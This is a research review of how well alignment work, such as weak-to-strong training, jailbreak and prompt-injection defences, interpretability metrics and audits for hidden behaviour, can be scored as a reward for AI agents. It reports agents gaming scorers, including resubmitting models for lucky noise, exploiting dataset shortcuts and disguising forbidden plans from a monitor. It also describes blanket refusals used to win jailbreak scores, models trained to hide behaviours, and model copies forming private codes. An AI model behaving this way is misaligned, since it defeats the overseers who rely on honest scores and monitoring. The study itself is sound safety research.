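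A predictor can do better than chance and still make the agents that use it perform worse. In *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), a quick method that chose the better of two programs 56% of the time lowered the final scores of all three agents tested with it.

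## Alignment problems that already have a score

Agents can also hill-climb on measures of alignment. In two studies Anthropic published in 2026, agents running on Claude invented training methods, used them to train other models, and built on whatever raised the score. The agents' own weights never changed, so the studies show what agents can find by searching with these scores, but not what they would learn if the scores were their training reward.

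### Weak-to-strong supervision

In the first study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, where a strong model learns from a weaker model's flawed labels. The student, Qwen3-4B-Base, had about eight times as many parameters as its teacher, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and its main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies was better. The score was performance gap recovered (PGR), which is 0 if the student only matches its teacher and 1 if it matches a strong model trained on correct labels.

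Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if it learned from correct labels. If the strong model reaches 64.6% after learning from the teacher's labels, its PGR is 4.6 ÷ 20 = 0.23. If it reaches 79.4%, its PGR is 0.97.

The accuracies in this example are invented, but the two PGRs are the study's main results. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and got a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

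The agents shared findings on a forum, and the researchers gave each one a different, vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress, though Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that they still reached almost three times the human score. Requiring a fixed workflow also reduced their progress. When free to choose, they tested an idea with little compute before starting a full training run.

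The comparison with people favors the agents. They had several times as many working hours as two people have in a week, and they could submit predictions to the scorer as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that these unlimited submissions effectively turned the test set into a validation set. The 0.97 is therefore the best of many scores on the same data. Luck probably can't explain the whole gap between 0.23 and 0.97, but results on other data are better evidence.

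The researchers tried two of the agents' methods on tasks that involved checking mathematics answers and code, changing only the methods' settings. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still twice the human result. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but did worse than the weak teacher on code. It relied on the strong model's own guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

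The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, where it improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The method estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of example, then uses the strong model's own predictions to correct the labels. Sonnet 4's predictions on the production data were too weak to correct much, perhaps because the researchers elicited them in too simple a way. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues give its PGR as 0.78, and another method scored 0.97. Neither account mentions testing the higher-scoring method in production.

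### Raising PGR without learning from the teacher

Besides choosing lucky seeds, the agents found several ways to raise PGR that the researchers had not predicted:

- They used shortcuts in the datasets. On mathematics, for example, the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so the student didn't need a teacher.
- They worked out some of the correct labels from changes in the score.
- On the coding task, they ran the programs to see whether they worked.

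Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it detected these hacks. When the researchers changed the scorer to prevent them, the agents found new ones.

Dataset shortcuts are especially hard to catch. Each task had a second test set of a different kind, such as harder coding problems, but some methods that relied on shortcuts did well on these too. Wen and colleagues therefore let the agents hill-climb only on the chat task, which was harder to hack. They recommend testing agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

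### Ten alignment failures

The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, covers a wider range of problems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten kinds of model misbehavior that have public benchmarks. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours.

In each attempt, an agent read the literature and the other agents' results, wrote a short paper describing a new method, and trained a small open model with it for about 30 minutes on one GPU. It had to write the paper before training, so it couldn't make up a justification to fit the result. A monitor read the code first and rejected any method that used benchmark data or learned from a stronger model's answers. A separate program then tested the trained model. Because the agents submitted a model instead of a list of predictions, they couldn't change one answer at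 a time to find out which were correct.

The score starts with the share of the gap that the method closes on each benchmark, measured from the untrained model's score to a perfect one. The scorer then takes the geometric mean of these shares:

score = (share₁ × share₂ × … × shareₙ)^(1/n)

If a method closes 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 50% and the geometric mean is 43%. If it closes 90%, 90% and 0%, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is 0%, so a method scored by the geometric mean has to improve on every benchmark to get more than zero.

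This works well in a search but could cause problems in training. If every rollout in a GRPO group left one benchmark unimproved, every reward would be 0 and the agent would learn nothing. The score also depends on proportional changes, so going from 1% to 2% on the weakest benchmark helps as much as going from 40% to 80% on another, even though the smaller change is probably noise with about 200 questions per benchmark. Compute would be less of an obstacle, since 10,000 attempts would take about 5,000 GPU-hours of training, plus testing time.

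The table shows the share of the gap closed by the agents' best method and, for the seven failures that people worked on, by the highest-scoring human idea. The human results don't take into account the check on general abilities, which some of the ideas failed.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the real goal | 96% | 0% |
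| Deception | States things it knows are false when pressured | 82% | 68% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in data it reads | 79% | 15% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% | 10% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% | 0% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or misuses personal information | 57% | – |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 23% |
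| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% | – |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | – |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 12% |

### The comparison with 28 researchers

The human ideas came from 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas and could spend up to eight hours on each. They couldn't test an idea, see its score or revise it, whereas the agents' figures are the best of roughly 150 attempts with feedback after each one. Picking the best of many noisy scores also inflates the agents' figures a little. Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't regard this as a direct comparison.

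In a short summary of the study, Anthropic reports a wider gap for deception, with the agents at 85% and people at 20%. The 85% averages the best methods from several runs, while the 20% averages all six human ideas. Comparing the agents' best with the people's best gives 82% against 68%.

The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea. This may reflect the value of feedback more than the quality of the ideas. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method were essentially the same, since both trained the model to give the answer under pressure that it would give without pressure. A fairer test would give people the same scorer and 48 hours to use it.

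Starting from human ideas didn't help the agents either. Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran 30 searches that each began from a human idea and 30 that didn't, and the two groups did about equally well. For jailbreaks, they also gave each of the five agents a different human idea. This made the agents' methods more varied at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts. In the first study, by contrast, different starting directions had helped a lot.

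Most of the methods were versions of published ones. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. In two extra searches, a language model rejected any idea it rated as not surprising enough. The scores were as good or better. In a separate audit, the new method for power seeking did much better than the original one, but the new method for sycophancy did worse.

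### What the capability check let through

A model can become safer by becoming less useful, so the scorer also tested each trained model on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. It rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests was entirely below the untrained model's.

This check misses large drops. The instruction test has 200 prompts, so the score of a model that follows 70% of them has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The check catches a drop only when the two confidence intervals stop overlapping, which requires a fall of about 13 points. Chen, Wen and Kirchner estimate that the smallest drop it would catch is 11 to 13 points.

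Instruction-following got worse in all ten winning models. In the models that won on prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination, the instruction-following score fell by 9.5 to 12 points, just within the check's limit. The winning method for reward hacking also lowered the mathematics score by 10 points.

Any one of these drops could be partly noise, but it is unlikely that all ten scores fell by chance. If training had no effect on instruction-following and each score was equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall about once in 1,000 times. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because several runs started from the same model and shared its baseline score. Anthropic nevertheless says in its summary that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". The full report makes the more cautious claim that the check rules out a collapse.

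A better check would use more prompts and compare the two models' answers prompt by prompt, which would make small drops easier to detect. The scorer could also subtract any loss of ability from the score, giving agents a reason to avoid drops too small for the check to catch.

### Tests that the agents didn't optimize for

For each failure, Chen, Wen and Kirchner held out one benchmark that tested the same kind of misbehaviour in a different setting. The agents never saw this benchmark or received scores on it. For hallucination, for example, the agents worked on benchmarks about sticking to a source, and the held-out one tested whether summaries were accurate. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard did better than the untrained model on the held-out benchmark.

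They then picked the leading method with the best held-out score and tested it with Petri, an open-source auditing tool. In a Petri audit, one language model invents a scenario meant to provoke the misbehaviour and talks to the model being tested. Another then rates the worst thing the tested model did from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both roles. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. The gains also held when the researchers applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, though the largest had only 14 billion parameters.

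For two failures, they also audited methods from lower down the leaderboard:

| Model audited | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method at the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The winning method for prompt injection moved the Petri rating 86% of the way to the best possible, and the benchmark score 79% of the way. For deception, the winning method moved the benchmark score 82% of the way but the Petri rating only 28%, so the benchmark greatly overstated the improvement in the audit. In both cases, a method from the middle of the leaderboard did about as well in the audit as the winner. Much of the later hill-climbing may therefore have raised the score without making the model noticeably safer, although four methods per failure are too few to be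 sure.

Using several benchmarks seems to matter. When agents hill-climbed on a single prompt-injection benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap there. On the other two benchmarks from the usual set, it widened the gap by 11.9% and closed 2.0% of it, respectively. Chen, Wen and Kirchner conclude that the method was overfitted to one benchmark, but the evidence is mixed because it also closed 69.4% of the gap on the held-out benchmark.

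A larger test on jailbreaks gave clearer results. Three teams of eight agents worked on different benchmarks, and each team raised its score on its own benchmark. Each team's winning method changed the average of three measures the team had not worked on by no more than 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each time, one of those measures improved and the other two got worse.

### Cheating

A monitor read the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones in full. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report cheating in 39 of them (2.4%). In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping that noise would raise its score. In ten it made training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. (Some did more than one of these.)

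Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, through a lucky rerun, and none became a winning method. But the count includes only the cheating that the monitor detected, and detection was easier because the agents wrote down what they were planning. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cases, but warns that this kind of monitoring may not work with future models.

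### Sonnet 5 and an early Opus 4.8

AI companies may eventually want agents to align models stronger than the agents are. As an early test, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored slightly higher than Sonnet 5 on a general capability index. This version had received some initial training on alignment data but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but couldn't change the training method. The score came from Petri audits covering all ten failures at once.

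In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score. The released version of Opus 4.8, with all of Anthropic's alignment training, closes 72%.

The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the 65% is the best of more than 50 attempts to raise this particular score, while the full alignment training also has to deal with problems that the audit doesn't measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also didn't test whether the improvement survives extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The result suggests that a small amount of data can fix much of what an audit finds, but not that it could replace the rest of the training.

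### Attack success rate as a reward

Jailbreaks and prompt injection differ from the other failures because they involve an attacker. Researchers usually measure defences against them with the attack success rate:

attack success rate = successful attacks ÷ attempted attacks

A scorer could reward an agent with 1 minus this rate, so a defence that cut the rate from 40% to 5% would raise the reward from 0.60 to 0.95.

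Some attacks are easier to score than others. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes tests at Google DeepMind in which an attack succeeds only if the model issues a specific command containing the user's private information, which a program can check exactly. Scoring a jailbreak requires judging whether the model's answer is harmful, and researchers often use another language model to do this. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) notes that researchers don't agree on how to judge success.

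The attack success rate also depends on the model's settings and how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts succeeds 63% of the time. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates are unsound because the studies measured different things. Using the same attacks, number of attempts and judge for every rollout makes the rewards comparable, though not with rates from other studies. An agent could still learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

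### Why the reward must also count needless refusals

A model that refuses every request has a jailbreak success rate of zero, so an agent rewarded only for lowering that rate can get a perfect score by making the model refuse everything. In the jailbreak searches that used a single benchmark, Chen, Wen and Kirchner rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On one benchmark, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the accepted ones. On another, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. One rejected model answered only 6% of harmless requests, while the required minimum was 58%.

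The same thing happened in a week-long search on GLM-4-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model. The score combined ten kinds of harm. The best accepted method scored 21.6, and the best rejected one scored 48.0. Needless refusals were at least part of the reason for 69 of the 73 rejections.

A pass-or-fail limit on refusals encourages agents to submit models that barely pass. The winning model in this search had a refusal rating of 1.047, above the limit of 1.024, but it passed because the bottom of its confidence interval was exactly at the limit. In a similar search on a 72-billion-parameter model, the winner passed by 0.001. When agents submit hundreds of models, some will pass by luck.

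The scorer could instead multiply the two measures:

reward = (1 − attack success rate) × share of harmless requests answered

A model that refuses everything then scores 0. One that blocks 95% of attacks and answers 90% of harmless requests scores 0.86, while one that blocks 99% and answers 60% scores 0.59. This removes the limit, but someone still has to choose how the score trades safety against helpfulness. The harmless requests should include some that resemble harmful ones. Otherwise, the model could learn to refuse whole topics without losing any reward.

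### Attackers who adapt

Measuring refusals against a fixed set of attacks makes defences look safer than they are, because real attackers change their methods when something stops working. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Shi and colleagues also found that small changes to an attack could get past many defences that had done well on a fixed set.

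Using a fixed set of attacks as a reward would make this worse, because the agent would keep whichever defences happened to block those attacks. The held-out benchmarks and Petri audits of Chen, Wen and Kirchner reduce the problem by using unfamiliar attacks, but they don't search for weaknesses in each defence. Closing 67% of the gap on jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would resist a determined attacker.

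A more realistic scorer would attack each new defence with a program that learns from its failed attempts. Google DeepMind continuously runs such attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini. Using them to compute a reward would add a lot of computation to every rollout, and a low success rate could mean either a good defence or a weak attacker. An automated attacker can also inflate its score by fooling the judge, so Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand, which would be impractical for thousands of rollouts.

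Shi and colleagues report that training Gemini on known attacks made it harder to attack and did not noticeably harm its other abilities. They don't consider this training sufficient by itself, because nobody can list every possible attack, so they also recommend defences in the software and hardware around the model.

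## Scoring explanations of what happens inside a model

Interpretability researchers try to explain the computation that produces a model's behaviour, while benchmarks for deception or jailbreaks measure the behaviour itself. As a language model reads text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations, and most interpretability research involves looking for meaning in them. According to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), two of the field's central ideas are features and circuits. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that represents a concept, such as French text. A circuit is a part of the network that carries out a recognizable procedure, such as copying an earlier word.

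Agents can run these experiments, but scoring the results is hard because nobody knows the true explanation of what a language model does. Researchers instead measure properties that a good explanation should have, though a bad explanation can have them too.

### Reconstruction and sparsity

An activation usually mixes many features together. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to separate them by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few features from a list of thousands. In its basic form, training minimizes this quantity:

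loss = reconstruction error + λ × total feature activity

The reconstruction error is the squared distance between the original activation and the SAE's version of it. The second term encourages the SAE to use few features at a time, and λ sets the weight of that term. Researchers usually compare how well SAEs with the same average number of active features reconstruct activations.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an SAE could score perfectly on both sparsity and reconstruction and still explain nothing. If it had an unlimited number of features, it could give every activation its own feature. Only one feature would be active at a time and the reconstruction would be exact, but the features would not show what different activations have in common.

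Rewarding sparsity can also distort the features. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with separate features for "pig" and "mammal" must activate both when the text mentions a pig. If it learns "pig" and "mammal except pig" instead, it can activate only one. For the same reason, a feature that seems to mean "starts with S" may be active on 95% of the words that start with S and miss the rest for no apparent reason.

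Another common measure replaces the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and checks how well the model still predicts text:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstructions) ÷ (loss with zeros − original loss)

"Loss with zeros" is the model's loss when researchers replace the activations with zeros, which is a very weak baseline. Suppose the original loss is 2.0, the loss with zeros is 10, and the loss with reconstructions is 2.5. The SAE then recovers 94% of the loss, even though the rise from 2.0 to 2.5 means the model assigns about 39% less probability to the correct next token.

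Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types and scored them on eight measures. A type called Matryoshka was slightly worse than others at reconstruction but much better at separating concepts. Larger lists of features improved reconstruction for every type but made most types worse at separating concepts. An agent rewarded for reconstruction would therefore tend to choose the wrong type of SAE and make it too large. Karvonen and colleagues also argue that there is no meaningful way to combine the eight measures into one score, which a reward requires.

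Some newer measures have turned out worse than reconstruction error. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested six evaluations from SAEBench. One of them, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as biographies in which every doctor is male. It then removes the SAE features most linked to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Chanin tried this on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. A perfect SAE, made from the true features, scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones. When the test removed 500 features instead of the usual ten, better SAEs tended to get lower scores.

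The scores are also too noisy to show small improvements. Chanin trained four similar versions of the Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each, and only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the versions, four of which measured reconstruction. On several of the other measures, a different version scored best with each seed, so an agent optimizing one of them would mostly be selecting lucky seeds. The most reliable of the newer measures tests whether a few SAE features are enough to recognize a concept, and it uses 113 datasets, compared with five in an older version.

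### Predicting when a feature is active

Someone still has to work out what each feature means. In the usual automated method, a language model reads passages that activate the feature and writes a short description. A language model then uses the description to guess which of a new set of passages activate the feature:

explanation score = correct guesses ÷ all guesses

Scoring a description by how well it predicts a feature's activity can give vague descriptions high scores. SAEBench tests descriptions on new passages, some that activate the feature and some chosen at random. Suppose a feature responds only to the word "plaintiff", and its description is "legal text". Few random passages are about law, so predictions based on this description would be almost perfect. Adding legal passages without the word "plaintiff" would expose the mistake. Even a precise description covers only what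 activates the feature, not how the feature affects the model's output.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on SAEs trained on transformers (the type of network behind most language models) whose weights were still random. These models had learned nothing, but the SAEs' features scored about as well as those from trained models. This is likely because even a random network turns different words into different activations, so an SAE can find features that respond to particular words. Those features are easy to describe, but they reflect the text rather than anything the model has learned.

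Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar problem with the SAEs themselves. SAEs with partly random features matched fully trained ones on explanation scores and two other measures. On artificial data with known features, trained SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* attributes the problem more to the automatic descriptions, which should improve as language models do. Either way, an agent could earn a high explanation score by studying a model with nothing in it to explain.

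### Explanations trained with a reward

One interpretability score has already served as a training reward. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used two copies of a language model. The first reads an activation and writes a few paragraphs about it. The second reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. The first copy's reward is higher when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original:

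reward = −(distance between original and rebuilt activation)²

For the open models in the study, they trained the first copy with GRPO, comparing several explanations of the same activation.

This reward doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. In some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving, because the two copies had developed a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training the models on ordinary summaries written by Claude, and by penalizing the writer for drifting too far from that starting point. To check the final explanations for a hidden code, they paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning of the words. The researchers still expect that enough training would produce a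 code.

With training, the explanations captured 60–80% of the variation in the activations, up from 30–40%. They also became more useful on tests with known answers, though accuracy on one classification test rose only from 83% to 86%. The writing got worse, and the rate of false claims about the text stayed about the same. Removing a false claim did little to raise the reward if the second copy could ignore the claim. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

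### The faithfulness of a circuit

To test a proposed circuit, researchers disable the rest of the network and see how well the model still does the task. Faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that the circuit preserves on its own:

faithfulness = (circuit's performance − performance with everything disabled) ÷ (whole model's performance − performance with everything disabled)

If the whole model gets 90% of answers right, the disabled model gets 50%, and the circuit gets 84%, then the circuit's faithfulness is (84 − 50) ÷ (90 − 50) = 0.85.

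The whole model always has a faithfulness of 1, so an agent could get a perfect score by naming the entire network as the circuit. The scorer therefore needs to penalize size, for example by subtracting a weight multiplied by the share of the network that the circuit keeps. The table applies three weights to four invented circuits.

| Share of the network kept | Faithfulness | Score, weight 0.1 | Score, weight 1 | Score, weight 5 |
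|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 40% | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.55 | −1.05 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0 | −4.00 |

A different circuit scores best under each weight. The right weight depends on how much detail the explanation's reader wants, so it can't be determined from the data.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, *MIB*, 2025) measures faithfulness at several circuit sizes and takes the area under the resulting curve, which avoids choosing a single weight (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). The choice of sizes still matters, because testing mostly small circuits favours methods that do well on them.

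A circuit can also be faithful and small without anyone understanding it. Some of the best methods in the benchmark find circuits by adjusting which parts of the network to keep until performance is high. These methods produce a list of connections, and someone still has to work out what they compute. Combining the results of several methods raised scores further, as blending models does in Kaggle contests.

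### Whether interpretability helps with another task

A scorer can test whether an explanation helps with a useful task instead of judging the explanation itself. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tried using SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. The SAEs did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the activations. The team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority, partly because of this result.

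In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on several tasks where SAEs had looked promising. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they warn that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to an SAE's usefulness.

These tasks give a clear outcome reward and compare interpretability methods with strong baselines. But a probe can detect harmful prompts without showing how the model represents harm. An agent trained on detection accuracy would probably get better at building probes, and it might stop trying to explain the model.

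### Models with a known answer

Researchers can also test explanations on models whose circuits are already known. InterpBench is a collection of small transformers trained to solve simple tasks with circuits chosen in advance. A scorer can compare the parts an agent names with the parts in the circuit. If the circuit has ten of the model's 100 parts, and the agent names 12 parts including nine of the right ones, it has found 90% of the circuit, and 75% of the parts it named are correct. Naming all 100 parts would find the whole circuit, but only 10% of the named parts would be correct, so this scorer doesn't need an arbitrary weight to rule out the whole model as an answer.

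Mueller and colleagues' benchmark has a related test for models whose internal workings nobody designed. Researchers choose a quantity that the model probably computes, such as whether to carry a one when adding two numbers. A method has to locate that quantity in the activations, and the scorer then changes it there and checks whether the model's answer changes as expected. Methods trained with labelled examples did best, and SAE features did no better than individual neurons. In the 2025 contest based on the benchmark, more flexible methods scored higher still. But a flexible method trained to make the intervention work could construct the quantity itself instead of finding one that the model uses.

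For real language models, the closest thing to a known answer is usually a published circuit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) examines an agent that designs its own experiments to analyse circuits, and argues that comparing its results with earlier human findings is an unreliable test. The original analysis may be incomplete, and the agent may remember it from training. The paper instead proposes scoring how similarly the parts of a circuit function, which doesn't require a human answer for comparison.

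### Finding hidden behaviour

The planted answer can also be a behaviour. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions flatter every user, and others subtly favour Russia's interests when discussing policy. They then trained the models not to admit to their behaviour when asked.

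The investigator, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model, used whatever extra tool it had, and submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A language model judged whether any guess was right. The table shows how often the agent succeeded with some of the tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
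| Many generated prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many generated openings that the model's answer must start with | 51.6% |
| Transcripts of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Changing the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model. The five that do raised the success rate on the easiest group of models from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, although SAEs added little. On the models with the strongest training against confessing, the same five tools lowered it by almost four points on average.

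The agent often had useful evidence but failed to use it. On models that secretly cheat on programming tests, the SAE showed features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. The tool that made models "more honest" led them to confess to faults they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger investigator would probably use the same tools better.

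AuditBench would need changes before it could serve as a training reward. An agent that learned the list of 14 behaviours could submit the same ten guesses every time and succeed on 71% of the models without examining any of them, which is better than the best tool in the table. Training would need a large supply of behaviours, with some held out for testing.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a harder target, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers built in 2025. Its training data included a fake academic study about 52 things that reward models (the programs that grade a chatbot's answers in training) supposedly prefer, such as chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and hide its reasons. An auditor succeeds by finding the common cause of the odd behaviours. Three of four human teams did this in the original study, according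 to Sheshadri and colleagues.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without access to the training data found the cause 12–15% of the time with written explanations of the model's activations, and less than 3% of the time with other tools. Typically, an agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read explanations that mentioned known biases in reward models.

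The result depended on which layer the explanations came from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from a later layer mentioned individual preferences but not their common cause. Someone auditing a new model wouldn't know in advance which layer to read.

### Do planted problems resemble natural ones?

Planted behaviours are probably easier to find than ones that arise by accident. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models given extra training for one narrow purpose. They compared each model's activations with those of the original model on unrelated text. An agent given the differences could usually identify the purpose, and did much better than agents that could only talk to the model. The researchers call these traces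 "artificially strong", because ordinary training mixes many kinds of data and should leave weaker, more scattered traces. They recommend mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the extra training.

AuditBench also shows how much the planting method matters. Across all tools, agents succeeded on 51.3% of attempts with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. The easiest models learned the behaviours from documents describing them, while the hardest learned from example conversations and were trained more strongly not to confess. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which group better represents future AI systems, so a reward based on one planting method could teach an agent to look for the wrong traces.

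Natural problems occasionally come with an answer that researchers can check. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English messages in Russian or another language. Written explanations of the activations suggested that the model had inferred early on that the user's first language was Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data, and later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply. Developers could turn solved cases like this into tasks for agents, though a person must investigate each one first.

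When no answer exists to score an explanation against, researchers can change something and check that the explanations change in the expected direction. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues altered Opus 4.6's activations to make it more or less inclined to treat a conversation as a test. The explanations then mentioned testing correspondingly more or less often. This is good evidence that the explanations reflect something real, but it can't show how inclined the model is to treat a conversation as a test.

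### Interpretability research in December 2026

The largest interpretability teams now put less emphasis on explaining models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on practical safety problems where it can measure progress.

Anthropic has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding how neural networks work, and now gives more attention to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may miss more of what they do. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier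 Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic also needs to investigate real incidents, such as models attacking outside computer systems, and these investigations often depend on knowing what the model was considering when it acted.

Lindsey says that as models do more reasoning without writing it down, it becomes more urgent to improve and use monitors that inspect activations directly. Monitoring activations through written explanations takes a lot of compute, because each activation takes hundreds of tokens to explain. In May 2026 Anthropic called these explanations impractical for large-scale monitoring during training.

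## Which parts of alignment research can be scored

Agents can already raise scores for resistance to jailbreaks, while interpretability researchers still lack a score that reliably favours true explanations. Whether a piece of alignment research can have a useful outcome reward depends on five conditions:

- Known answer. Researchers can find out now, rather than years later, whether a result is right or how good it is.
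- Right target. Work that scores higher really is better at what researchers want.
- Resistance to optimization. This remains true after an agent has tried thousands of ways to raise the score.
- Transfer. What works on the models in the test also works on stronger ones.
- Affordable testing. A scorer can run the test often enough to guide or train an agent.

A task can have a known answer and still be scored in a way that leaves out something important. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code often did what the task required, but the projects couldn't easily have used it because of problems such as poor formatting and missing tests. The study is small and the model is old, but it shows how an automatic score can overestimate the quality of an agent's work.

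A good target can also stop working once an agent optimizes for it. Suppose one method in 1,000 gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scorer. A researcher who tries 20 methods has a 2% chance of finding one. An agent that tries 10,000 will find about ten, and these will probably rank near the top of its leaderboard.

### Seven kinds of alignment work

| Work | Possible score | Condition most likely to fail |
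|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak defences | Attacks blocked and harmless requests answered | Resistance to optimization |
| Weak-to-strong training | PGR | Transfer |
| Detecting planted objectives | Whether the agent names the objective | Right target |
| Designing evaluations | Whether the evaluation separates models trained to misbehave from ordinary ones | Right target |
| Predicting how a future model will generalize | Accuracy once the model exists | Known answer |
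| Judging a safety case | Whether the stated probabilities turn out to be right | Known answer |
| Conceptual work | Expert opinion | Known answer |

Jailbreak defences come closest to meeting all five conditions. Researchers can attack a model today and count how many attacks succeed, and a defence is useful even if it only protects today's models. But agents can fit their defences to a fixed set of attacks, and testing against attackers that adapt is more expensive.

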